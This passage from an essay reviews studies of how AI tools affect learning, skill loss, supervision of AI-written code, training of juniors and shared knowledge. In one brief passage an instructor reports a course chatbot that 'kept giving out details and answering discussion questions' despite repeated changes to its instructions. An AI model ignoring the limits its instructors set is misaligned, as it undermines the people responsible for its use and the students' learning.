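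*The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education and Student Learning Outcomes* (Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, 2024) is a much smaller early study of programming. It followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks while they learned React, which the novices in the explanation-gate experiment also had to use. Students who relied more on LLMs to generate or debug code tended to get lower final grades. The link between grades and using LLMs for explanations was weaker and not statistically significant.

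This looks like the familiar difference between delegation and explanation-seeking use, but the sample is too small to establish it. With 32 students, a correlation of −0.35 is barely significant, and the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.6. A slightly weaker correlation for explanations could therefore miss the threshold even if the two true correlations were equal. Struggling students may also have asked for code more often. Jošt and colleagues had no exam scores from before students started using AI, so they could not track each student's change as the Chinese study did.

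### Support agents when the AI was down

Employers rarely test their staff without the tools they normally use, so most workplace records show only assisted performance. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found an exception in the records of 5,172 agents who provided customer support by text chat at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that followed each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggested replies.

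The company introduced the assistant at different times for different agents, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences here too. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience performed about as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The most experienced agents worked a little faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

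Sometimes the assistant stopped working because of a technical fault, and agents had to answer on their own. They still handled chats faster than before they had the assistant, whereas they should have gone back to their old speed if they had only been passing on its suggestions. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the assistant for longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

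These agents were mostly acquiring a skill, apparently in part by reading good answers. The assistant's suggestions drew on the conversations of the company's best agents, so a new agent saw dozens of examples of expert replies a day. Each example arrived while she was dealing with the problem it addressed, and the customer's next message showed whether it had worked. She also had to read the suggestion before sending it, since a wrong answer would prolong the conversation. A student copying homework has much less reason to read what she copies.

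The evidence is limited because outages were rare and short, and faster chats don't necessarily solve customers' problems well. Nobody randomized how closely agents followed the suggestions, so those who followed them may have been more eager to learn. They may also have picked up useful phrases without understanding the software any better, although knowing what to say is a large part of the job. The agents kept only part of what they gained with the assistant, so their assisted performance overstates how much they had learned.

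### Colonoscopies with and without AI

A study of Polish doctors deals with the loss of an existing skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

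After the software arrived, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others, as part of a trial. The researchers mainly compared how well the doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, working without it | 648 | 22.4% |
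| After AI arrived, working with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But this is a before-and-after comparison. A difference-in-differences analysis would also need detection rates for both periods from similar centers that hadn't introduced AI. Without them, we can't tell whether detection would have fallen over that winter anyway, for instance because different patients came in. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the doctors were also much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more.

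The last row of the table supports this objection. The software is supposed to help doctors find adenomas, but their detection rate with it was 25.3 percent, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. One would expect this drop if something else, such as a heavier workload, had lowered detection both with and without the software. However, the difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't rule out harm from the AI.

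Even if AI did cause the fall, missed practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and the number they did this way fell by only about a fifth. They had done thousands of examinations, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so looked less carefully when it was off. That habit could be just as dangerous for patients, but correcting it might take less time than teaching a skill that a doctor never learned.

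## Experiments that make the learner do more of the work

If people learn less with AI because they miss practice, restoring that practice while they keep using the AI should remove the loss. The results for the guided tutor in Turkey and the explanation gate for novice programmers both fit this prediction, although each may also have helped in other ways.

Few experiments meet the two requirements for testing the prediction. First, open use of an AI must harm learning in the setting studied. Otherwise there is no loss to remove, and a better result must come from something else. Second, the change being tested must give learners more of the work, not just better information or more time.

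### The same AI, used differently

Three randomized experiments compared people who had the same AI but used it differently. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, had students work through a fixed sequence of prompts. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, emailed students advice on how to study with a course chatbot. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, asked pupils to take notes while using an LLM.

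| Experiment | Learners with AI | What the guided learners did | Test | Gain over the same AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 62 undergraduates, United States | Used five set prompts per topic | Right after studying | 0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | 289 econometrics students, Chile | Got three emails of advice | Final exam | 0.22 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | 160 pupils aged 14 to 15, England | Took notes | Three days later | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |

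Hou's experiment found the largest gain but provides the least evidence about practice. All the students read the same slides on construction, a subject new to them. One group then reread the slides, another asked the AI whatever they liked, and a third made five requests to the AI about each topic. They asked it to explain the concept simply, list its key points in order of importance, give a real-world example, compare it with something students confuse it with, and correct the most important misconception. The groups averaged 15.4, 15.7 and 18.9 out of 27 points, respectively.

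Students who used the AI freely did about as well as those who reread the slides (a difference of 0.09 SD), so there was no loss for the set prompts to make up. The prompts also gave little of the work back to the student. As worded, they have the AI pick out and rank the key points, although Hou and colleagues describe the sequence as getting learners to organize and integrate the material. The gain was clear only on questions that asked for explanations, and the AI had just produced explanations in response to the prompts. Perhaps the sequence simply made students cover each topic more fully. Eight of the 37 students assigned to it also dropped out of the analysis, compared with four of the 37 who used the AI freely, and in groups this small the difference could affect the result.

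In the Chilean experiment, all the students could use a version of ChatGPT loaded with ten semesters of course material. Emails encouraged them to treat it as a tutor and work step by step, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told them to verify its answers. The share who passed the final exam rose from 65 to about 77 percent. As in Hou's experiment, the gain came from open-response questions, and multiple-choice scores barely changed.

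Students who got the emails also used the chatbot more, so they may simply have studied more. Gallegos has some evidence against this from a separate experiment in the same course before the midterm, which only encouraged students to use the chatbot. That encouragement raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points, the same as the later advice did, but midterm scores rose by just 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.2 SD.

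About a third of the control group also saw the advice, partly through friends, so the effect of reading it was probably larger than 0.22 SD. Because 95 percent of the control group used some AI tool to study, the experiment compares guided with unguided AI use. It can't show whether the unguided students learned less than they would have without AI.

Written advice didn't raise scores in the Esperanto experiment, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026). Those students had about 20 minutes to practice a language they didn't need, while the Chilean students had to pass econometrics to enter the master's stage of their degree.

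The English experiment had the smallest gain but comes closest to a clean test. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, every pupil used a chatbot without taking notes. For the other, some took notes without the chatbot and some took notes while using it. The pupils didn't know they would be tested. Three days later, they remembered and understood more of the passage they had taken notes on, whether or not they had also used the chatbot for it.

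Each pupil served as their own comparison and the time limits left little room for extra study, so having learners do some of the work themselves seems to have improved learning with the same AI. But no pupil read a passage without using the chatbot or taking notes, so we don't know whether the chatbot alone did any harm. No pupil took notes both with and without the chatbot either, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether the chatbot added anything to the notes. Most pupils preferred using the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

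In a smaller study in Tehran, training students to use AI changed how they asked for help more clearly than whether they practiced. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, divided 50 statistics students into three groups with similar earlier scores. One practiced without AI, one used it freely, and one used it after training in six rules, such as asking for one step at a time. The reasoning came before the final answer in all of the guided group's chats and in 22 percent of the other AI group's. Requests for stepwise hints rose from 7 to 41 percent. But only 26 percent of the guided chats included active practice such as self-testing, compared with 11 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

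The guided students also seemed to do better on unaided quizzes, but Amanlou and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Only 37 students were left in the analysis, and the researchers had regrouped four people according to how they had actually used the AI. Regrouping could skew the comparison, because people who follow study advice may be better students anyway.

### Tools built to teach

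A tool can also leave more of the work to the learner by not giving the answer. In an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026), which Mayr describes, students solved a programming task without AI, with a tutor called Iris that gives advice but doesn't reveal the solution, or with a general-purpose chatbot that gave answers. Both AI groups scored higher on the task and were less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more. Students who used Iris did no better on knowledge than those who used the chatbot.

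This counts against the idea that withholding answers always makes people learn more. It is less of a problem for the argument about lost practice, because the open chatbot did no measurable harm for Iris to prevent. TUM's summary, *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, still favors the hint-based tutor for balancing support with challenge, although the learning results give no reason to prefer it.

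Mayr also describes a more encouraging test of Decomposition Box, a tool that works out a solution with the learner step by step and adjusts its help to the learner's progress. Learners gained more with it than in a baseline condition, but the test included only 24 learners.

In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave their AI tutor a harder test by comparing it with an active-learning class, in which students spend much of the time working on problems and questions instead of listening. According to *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), the students with the AI tutor learned significantly more and reported being more engaged. The experiment shows that a carefully built tutor can beat a good class, but not that the tutor's restrictions were the reason, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes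 point out that students could choose how long to spend, so the result reflects both how long they studied and how much they learned per minute.

A much larger experiment, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), used AI tutors with very few restrictions. Its 2,383 students took either the mathematics or the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for graduate school, and reviewed their mistakes for five minutes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the test, and finally took a new version of the section without help. The AI tutors were 13 general-purpose models with two short sets of instructions, one for planning a lesson and writing practice problems and one for tutoring.

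Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points (roughly 0.4 SD) more than those who watched videos, which is one or two more right answers out of 27. They finished 0.6 points behind students with human tutors. That difference met the researchers' criterion for equivalence, although the verbal section alone did not. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session, and the researchers put the cost of a human tutor at 75 dollars an hour.

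An hour of unrelated videos is a weak comparison. No group spent the hour on practice questions from a book or used an ordinary chatbot as they pleased, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from an hour of working on GRE questions. In the mathematics sessions, students who got more practice problems right also gained more. We would expect this if students learn by doing, but keener students would probably do better on both. The test came straight after the tutoring, so we don't know how long the gains lasted.

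The best evidence from real courses comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which studied classes over whole terms. Instructors of 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis designed AI tools for their own students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared exam results with those from earlier years. On exams without AI, students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 SD higher (range 0.06 to 0.59 SD).

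Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got the answer. They also built practice tutors, role-playing exercises and simulations, and the average class combined three kinds of use. Li and colleagues can't tell which of these worked. An instructor who spends weeks designing such tools may also think harder about the rest of the course. Recorded student engagement didn't rise, which may be a sign that the tools didn't work by getting students to do more. But the records mostly covered things like attendance and homework completion, and could easily have missed extra practice at home.

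Still, students in the control classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots in their own time, as most students do. If so, the comparison is close to the one a university faces when deciding whether to add a better-designed tool to the AI its students already use.

### When the guidance ends

Most people will eventually use AI without a teacher's rules, so it matters whether guidance leaves them with better habits. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught first-year programming students in Toronto to prompt AI for help with learning. In a good prompt, for example, a student would say how much they already knew, what they found difficult and that the AI shouldn't give the solution. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four lessons and analyzed results from the 431 who completed every stage.

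| Lesson | Median time | Prompt score, right after | Prompt score, six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 min | +8 points | +6 points | 67% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 min | +39 points | +15 points | 71% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 min | +45 points | +17 points | 69% |
| Writing prompts with feedback | 37 min | +51 points | +24 points | 71% |

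Students who did more of the work in the lesson became better at writing prompts and kept some of that skill for six weeks. But the groups' scores on the final programming exam didn't differ significantly. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since differences of up to about 7 points remain possible and every group had at least a reminder. The prompt test asked students to write a prompt on behalf of an imaginary classmate, so students who did well on it may still paste in a whole assignment of their own when the deadline is close.

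Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, got a similar result with an interface that structured students' requests to ChatGPT. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025), students in a graduate robotics course who used the interface learned no more than the others. Those who more often asked questions to understand something did learn more, but they had chosen to ask that way. The students' prompts improved while they used the interface and went back to normal afterward.

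Their next experiment, *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026), compared two tutors in the same kind of course. A Socratic tutor answered requests with questions that led students toward a solution. If a request was unclear or asked for the answer, a prompt tutor suggested better versions and made students improve it before it would respond. After three lab sessions over six weeks, students could use an unrestricted chatbot for a three-week project.

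Of the 29 Socratic-tutor students who used that chatbot, 13 mostly asked it questions to understand things, compared with four of the 23 prompt-tutor students. The two groups hadn't differed in this way during the labs. This is the only evidence here that a restricted tutor can change how people use an unrestricted one, and it comes from a small group of volunteers. There was also no group without a tutor, so the difference may have arisen because the prompt tutor taught students to ask worse questions. In the last lab session, nearly half of the revised prompts that started from the prompt tutor's suggestions copied them unchanged.

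In the last lab session, the Socratic students improved by 0.72 SD more than the prompt-tutor students, but this is weaker evidence that they learned more than its size suggests, because they had started that session 0.52 SD behind. They finished only about 0.2 SD ahead, and part of their improvement may have been a return to their usual level after a poor pretest. In the first two sessions, the groups improved about equally. Students nonetheless thought the prompt tutor had helped their learning more.

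### Learners can go elsewhere

A guided tutor protects practice only while the learner keeps using it. Students in the Turkish classrooms worked on supplied laptops in supervised sessions, but a student at home who gets a question from the tutor can open another tab and get the answer. Brender and colleagues note that students resist restrictive interfaces, even when they recognize the benefits, and sometimes find ways around them to get full responses. Instructors also can't always prevent a tutor from giving too much help. One instructor Li and colleagues interviewed changed the chatbot's instructions several times, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

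Suppose ten homework problems take 15 minutes each with the guided tutor and one minute each with an ordinary chatbot. A student who stays with the tutor works for two and a half hours instead of ten minutes. Suppose also that using the ordinary chatbot lowers exam scores by 0.2 SD and that the tutor prevents this loss. If half the class switches to the chatbot, the class average still falls by 0.1 SD. The students who switch are probably the ones who most wanted the answers, so the tutor mainly protects those who needed it least.

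People who want to improve can have the same trouble. Two of the Turkish study's researchers ran a chess experiment during a 12-week training program. As Contractor and Reyes describe it, one version of the AI gave tips only at moments the system selected, while the other also let players ask for help whenever they liked. The players who could ask for help ended up behind the others, although nobody was grading them and they had joined a chess club to get better.

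Chatbot companies now offer study modes, which make a chatbot act more like a tutor. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in 2025, and Google and Anthropic have built similar modes into Gemini and Claude. In a study mode, the chatbot tends to ask what the learner already knows, give hints and go through a problem in steps. The learner chooses whether to turn the mode on and can turn it off at any time.

Amanlou and colleagues write that controlled classroom evidence on this kind of guidance is still limited, and their own study gave students rules instead of a special mode. None of the experiments above tested a commercial study mode. Trials of tutors that students can't leave are a poor substitute because they can't show how often students would keep a study mode on, which is the main uncertainty. A useful trial would turn the mode on by default for a random half of students, let anyone switch it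 off, and give all the students an exam without AI at the end of the term. The comparison should include students who switched the mode off, because their choice is part of what the trial measures.

### What a learner can do

Until such trials exist, learners who want to keep some of the practice have to arrange it themselves. The steps below follow from the argument about lost practice, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

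| Step | Evidence from experiments with AI |
|---|---|
| Try the problem before asking | Most instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues required this, but no experiment here tested it separately |
| Ask for a hint or a concept instead of the solution | Mixed: the Turkish tutor prevented a loss, but Iris did no better than an ordinary chatbot |
| Explain an AI solution before using it | The explanation gate helped novices fix a later bug, in one experiment |
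| Take notes in one's own words | Kreijkes and colleagues found a small gain after three days |
| Have the AI set practice questions | Part of the advice that raised exam scores for Gallegos, along with other suggestions |
| Solve the problem again later without help | Untested in these experiments |

The programmer with the download script could first spend ten minutes trying to work out on her own why one missing file stopped the other downloads. If she is still stuck, she could ask about the library's rules and write the fix herself, or ask for the code and explain each line before she runs it. A week later, she could write the same function again from an empty file.

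Older evidence for that last step is mixed, since the benefit of recalling a text didn't carry over to problem solving in van Gog and Kester's experiment. The step is still worth taking because she finds out what she can do without the AI, which people often misjudge.

A complete beginner should probably study a full solution and then solve a similar problem alone, until she knows enough to try a problem before seeing its solution.

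Doing all of this for every task would use up much of the time the AI saves, so it makes more sense to do it only for the few skills a person wants to have.

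## Whether the skill that is lost still matters

Skipping practice only does harm if someone will need the skill later. The programmer with the download script never learned why one missing file stopped the other downloads. If an AI model will always be available to fix such failures, she may have lost very little by not learning this.

People who think the lost skill no longer matters can point to plenty of precedents. Most programmers stopped writing machine instructions by hand once compilers (programs that translate more readable languages into those instructions) could do it, and they used the time to write larger programs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, the programmer Simon Willison estimated that about 95 percent of the code he produces wasn't typed by him. If people rarely write code by hand, a learner who misses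 practice at it may be no worse off than one who never learned to write machine instructions.

Whether a lost skill still matters depends on whether the learner will ever do the task herself, whether somebody needs the skill to check the AI's work, and whether people value the skill for itself. These answers can differ. Nobody needs a human to play chess, for example, but millions of people still want to play it well.

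### Where the saved effort goes

Masley argues in *The lump of cognition fallacy* that thinking usually leads to more things to think about. He therefore rejects the assumption, made in many complaints about chatbots, that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do and a person misses out on any that a machine does. The fallacy's name, which he credits to Louis Anslow, comes from the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. Someone who watches a film leaves the story, music and lighting to other people, but may come away with more to think about than if she had imagined a story herself. Masley has chatbots search for sources, then reads and checks them himself.

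However, Masley doesn't defend delegating homework. He thinks it's bad to outsource thinking that builds "complex tacit knowledge you'll need for navigating the world in the future". He also thinks it's bad to outsource thinking that shows care for someone, is a valuable experience in itself, would be deceptive to fake, or addresses a high-stakes problem where the user doesn't fully trust the AI. His argument shows that people who use AI needn't think less overall, but they can think a great deal and still not learn a particular skill, such as programming.

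In *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), a reply to Masley, Johannes accepts most of this list but thinks it covers far more of daily life, because people also build knowledge by doing repetitive work. As a piano student, Johannes tried to learn jazz improvisation by improvising, and kept playing similar riffs. A tutor explained that good improvisers learn many existing tunes by heart and build new phrases from pieces of them. Johannes also suggests that a researcher who delegates all of a project's administration gains time for research but may lose the basis for high-level decisions about the project.

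The jazz story is one person's experience, though it fits Logan's theory that people get better partly by memorizing particular cases. It also suggests that delegating the dull tasks and keeping the interesting ones is a problem for beginners, who often can't tell which dull tasks build the skill they want. But Johannes goes too far in claiming that we always lose something when we automate a process. The loss can be tiny, as it was for the experienced learner on the practice curve.

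Willison thinks programmers can use the time they save to attempt more. In 2023, he wrote that what excited him most about AI was how it let him be more ambitious with his projects. This is possible because someone who codes ten times as fast can try ten ideas in the time one used to take, according to a passage Willison (2024) quoted.

More attempts could also mean more learning. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a feature by hand. An agent could write it in the background, and she could then spend half an hour reading and adjusting the code. In four hours she could study eight features this way. If studying one feature teaches her more than an eighth of what she would learn by writing it, she learns more in the same four hours.

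That calculation assumes that the eight features are different enough to teach her something new and that she spends half an hour on each. Most of the students who built a tic-tac-toe page with a coding agent didn't review its edits file by file. Molina (2026), in *Am I a Prehistoric Developer?*, objects that a short review creates an illusion of competence, because an explanation the AI has put together feels clear. Molina relies partly on the "learning pyramid", a popular chart with little research behind it, but Roediger and Karpicke's finding that rereaders were overconfident is better evidence for the same point.

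Willison also uses the term "cognitive debt" for what happens when programmers lose track of how their agents' code works. He thinks a glance is enough for simple code, such as a function that fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format, but that new features become harder to plan when programmers no longer understand the core of an application. Willison (2026) also thinks that people with significant coding experience can direct agents very effectively, even if that experience is a few years old. His own success with agents may therefore depend on skills he built by writing code himself. It doesn't show that a beginner who starts with agents would acquire the same skills, and the junior patent lawyers' uneven results are a reason to doubt it.

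### The calculator comparison

People who expect AI to do little harm often point to calculators. Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports on calculators in school. When students used calculators alongside traditional lessons, the average student got better at basic skills with paper and pencil, except in grade 4, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage those skills.

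*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 newer studies and separated the tests that allowed calculators from those that didn't. Ellington published a later version in 2003. The table compares students who had used calculators in class with those who hadn't.

| Skill and students | Calculators allowed in the test | No calculators in the test |
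|---|---|---|
| Calculation, low-ability students | Better | Better |
| Calculation, average students up to grade 8 | Better | No difference |
| Calculation, average high-school students | Better | Better |
| Calculation, high-ability students | Better | No difference |
| Problem solving, all grades | Better | Better |

The second column shows performance with assistance, and the third shows performance without it. Students who had used calculators did no worse without them, unlike the Turkish students who had used the open chatbot. Ellington had too little data to say much about how well students retained their skills, and couldn't analyze transfer.

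These results are good evidence that schools can introduce a powerful tool without harming the skill it replaces, but weak evidence that losing a skill is harmless, because the students mostly didn't lose it. Teachers had added calculators to ordinary lessons, so students presumably still practiced written methods. A student who has a chatbot do all her homework doesn't get that practice.

A calculator does a smaller part of the problem than an LLM can. If a question asks how many 12-seat vans a school needs for 150 pupils, the student has to know to divide 150 by 12 and to round the calculator's answer of 12.5 up to 13. An LLM can do all of this from a photograph of the question.

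The grade 4 result may be closer to what happens with AI. Pupils of nine or ten are often still learning written multiplication and division, which a calculator does for them. But this explanation is a guess, and one grade out of 13 could stand out by chance.

### Checking what the AI produces

The main practical argument for keeping skills that AI has is that people need them to check its work. People rarely need to check a calculator's arithmetic, but AI models make mistakes that are harder to predict.

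When factories brought in robots and accountants software, people moved from doing the work to supervising it but remained responsible for the result. Shen and Tamkin expect the same in programming. In high-stakes applications, people may test and debug AI-written code before anyone uses it, but this makes the software safer only if they can understand the code and find the errors.

They think some programming skills matter more than others for supervising AI. A supervisor needs to debug, read code well enough to verify what it does, and understand a library's main ideas well enough to judge whether the AI has used it properly. Remembering a function's exact syntax matters less. By this standard, the programmer with the download script can safely forget how to spell the library's commands, but she should know that one failed task cancels the others.

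This argument is about safety-critical work, and their experiment didn't test it directly. The developers who did badly on the Trio quiz didn't have to check AI-written code for a hospital or an aircraft. They would plausibly miss more errors in real software too, but an experiment would have to measure that.

Some experienced programmers describe the same link between doing and checking. In *It’s 2026, and I’m still leery of using LLMs to generate code*, Keleher (2026) describes many AI-written changes that looked reasonable but turned out wrong when Keleher investigated the problem independently. By trying to write code, Keleher learns which approaches fail and how the parts of a system fit together, and can then review other code with more confidence. In *We should be more tired than the model*, Boykis says she sometimes writes the first version by hand and has an agent review it, or works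 on a problem for 20 minutes before turning to the agent. This is slower, but she thinks it makes her better at using the tool in the long run.

Supervisors may not have to learn by writing everything themselves. Judging by Kessler's LISP experiment, someone whose job is to check code might do best to practice checking it. A course could give students AI-written programs with planted bugs, then show them which bugs they missed. None of the experiments with programmers tried this, but it could teach supervision faster than months of writing code by hand.

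Better models affect the argument in several ways at once. They make fewer mistakes, but people also give them more work, and the mistakes that remain are likely to be harder to spot. Here is an invented example:

| Per month | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the AI makes to the code | 100 | 1,000 |
| Changes with an error | 10 | 10 |
| Errors a skilled reviewer catches | 8 | 3 |
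| Errors an unskilled reviewer catches | 3 | 1 |
| Errors caught because of the reviewer's skill | 5 | 2 |

With the better model, seven errors get past the skilled reviewer instead of two, so the software may be less safe. But her skill prevents fewer errors than before, so it has become more valuable only if each error now does at least two and a half times as much damage. That could easily happen if people trust the better model with more important systems.

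According to TeamDay's *The Training Ladder Problem*, a summary of an interview with the economist Luis Garicano, people are a bottleneck as long as the AI makes many mistakes and needs their supervision. The need for supervision is a reason to keep the skill, but only while people can still improve the AI's output. At some point they may not be able to, because another AI model would catch every mistake before a human reviewer did.

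Until then, I think the argument for keeping the skill gets weaker for most programmers and stronger for a few. The developer of an internal website will have less and less reason to check code line by line. Someone responsible for software that controls medical equipment will need to understand it better than before, because only the difficult errors will be left. People also need a skill when the tool is unavailable, as the Polish doctors did on days without the colonoscopy software.

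### Who pays to train beginners

Even if the world needs experts, firms may have little reason to train them. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm won't want to pay for general training if a rival can then hire the trained worker. Garicano explains in *The AI Becker problem* (Silicon Continent) that employers get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. AI can increasingly do this sort of work.

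Garicano and Rayo model how AI changes this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). In their model, a junior has no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later, so she accepts a wage below the value of what she produces. AI does the basic work almost for free, so she has to know more before she is useful. But AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which makes training them more worthwhile.

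The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than the AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

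A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces one unit of value a year and everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year. During training, the junior hands over everything she produces. The partner teaches her just fast enough that she would rather stay than leave with what she already knows. If she has T years of training left, her future as a trained lawyer is worth e^(−0.1T) times what it will be worth once she finishes. She will stay only if leaving is worth no more than that, so she can know just enough to produce that fraction of a trained lawyer's output. Added up over the whole training period and discounted to its start, the partner's gain is:

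gain = T·e^(−0.1T)

Longer training gives the partner more years of the junior's work, but the junior has to start with less knowledge and so produces less at first. The partner gains most when training lasts 10 years, with the junior starting at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a trained lawyer's output. If AI alone can produce more than that, a junior who starts at that level is no use to the partner, who must start her at a higher level and so has less left to teach.

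| AI's output compared with a trained lawyer's | Ratio | Length of training | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 83% | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.5 |

So the partner loses little when the ratio first falls below e, and much more as the AI gets close to the trained lawyer. If taking on a junior costs the firm the equivalent of two units, it would stop hiring juniors somewhere between the last two rows. The table leaves out AI's benefit to experts, though. If AI also doubled what a trained lawyer produces, the gain at each ratio would double and would cover the cost even at a ratio of 1.2.

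The model's most important assumption is that juniors can get the knowledge only from the senior and can offer only their work in exchange. If they could learn much of it from AI, they would need less from the senior. The customer support agents did seem to learn from their assistant's suggestions. Willison (2025) quotes a passage about junior developers who spend twenty minutes evaluating options that an AI suggests instead of three hours looking for the right tool, and use the saved time to learn. The passage says that hiring juniors has become a better bet. But it describes juniors who use AI well, and many people in the experiments didn't.

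Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions research showing that hiring has fallen for entry-level workers, but not experienced ones, in the occupations most exposed to AI. We'd expect this if firms were saving money now in a way that would leave them with fewer experts later. We'd also expect it if firms needed fewer people in those occupations and were avoiding layoffs by not replacing those who left.

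Some of the remedies are other ways to pay for training. Juniors could accept lower pay after they finish, or governments could subsidize apprenticeships. Rayo prefers to have universities teach broad principles, so that graduates start out more useful than the AI. That could help, but students can also delegate to AI the coursework meant to teach them those principles.

### Whether shared knowledge shrinks

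When someone works out a problem, other people can benefit. If the programmer had found out why her downloads stopped and explained it on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, her explanation would mostly have helped strangers. She has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to ask an AI instead.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice can reduce what people contribute to shared knowledge. In the model, people need general knowledge, such as how a software library handles errors, and knowledge of their own situation, such as what their script should do when a file is missing. Each kind makes the other more useful. A person's effort to learn produces both, and the general knowledge adds to what the whole community knows. When AI agents give people advice about their own situation,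 people put less effort into learning and so add less to the community's knowledge.

Knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose a community loses a fifth of its useful knowledge every year. A stock of 100 units stays the same if people add 20 a year. If AI leads them to add only 10, the stock should shrink to 50, where it also loses 10 a year. But people with less general knowledge to build on get less out of learning, so they may add even less than 10, and the stock keeps falling.

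In the model, this can lead to what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, where general knowledge disappears and even excellent personal advice is of little use. The collapse requires accurate AI and people who respond to it by learning much less. AI can make people better off overall if it is moderately accurate, but worse off in the long run if it is very accurate. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) therefore describes a policy of pausing AI agents until knowledge has recovered, then permanently limiting their accuracy. That would be a drastic step to take based on a theoretical model.

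Acemoglu and colleagues' main assumption is that general knowledge comes from people's own efforts to learn, but they also consider AI that produces new knowledge by itself. As long as this AI isn't a perfect substitute for human effort, they get similar results, except that some general knowledge always remains. How much remains depends on how much AI can discover, and they mention its role in designing new proteins. In fields where AI makes most of the discoveries, the collapse they describe seems unlikely.

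The model also simplifies people. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in a generation is identical and chooses the same amount of effort, and that generations don't overlap. In reality, older people can pass on what they know, and some people enjoy learning even when it brings no other benefit. Robbins argues that including older people would change the paper's main results about stability. The Stone Center notes that AI erodes shared knowledge only where people can easily cut back on learning, so professions with compulsory training would also be safer.

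Some evidence supports the first step. Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen as people have turned to AI for the same help, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean that programmers know less. Many of the missing questions may have been repeats of ones already answered, and losing those would do little harm.

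Garicano and Rayo's model and this one support the last premise without relying on the learner's own interests. It can make sense for one student to skip a skill, or for one firm to stop training juniors, even if everyone would be worse off if all students or firms did the same.

### Skills people value for themselves

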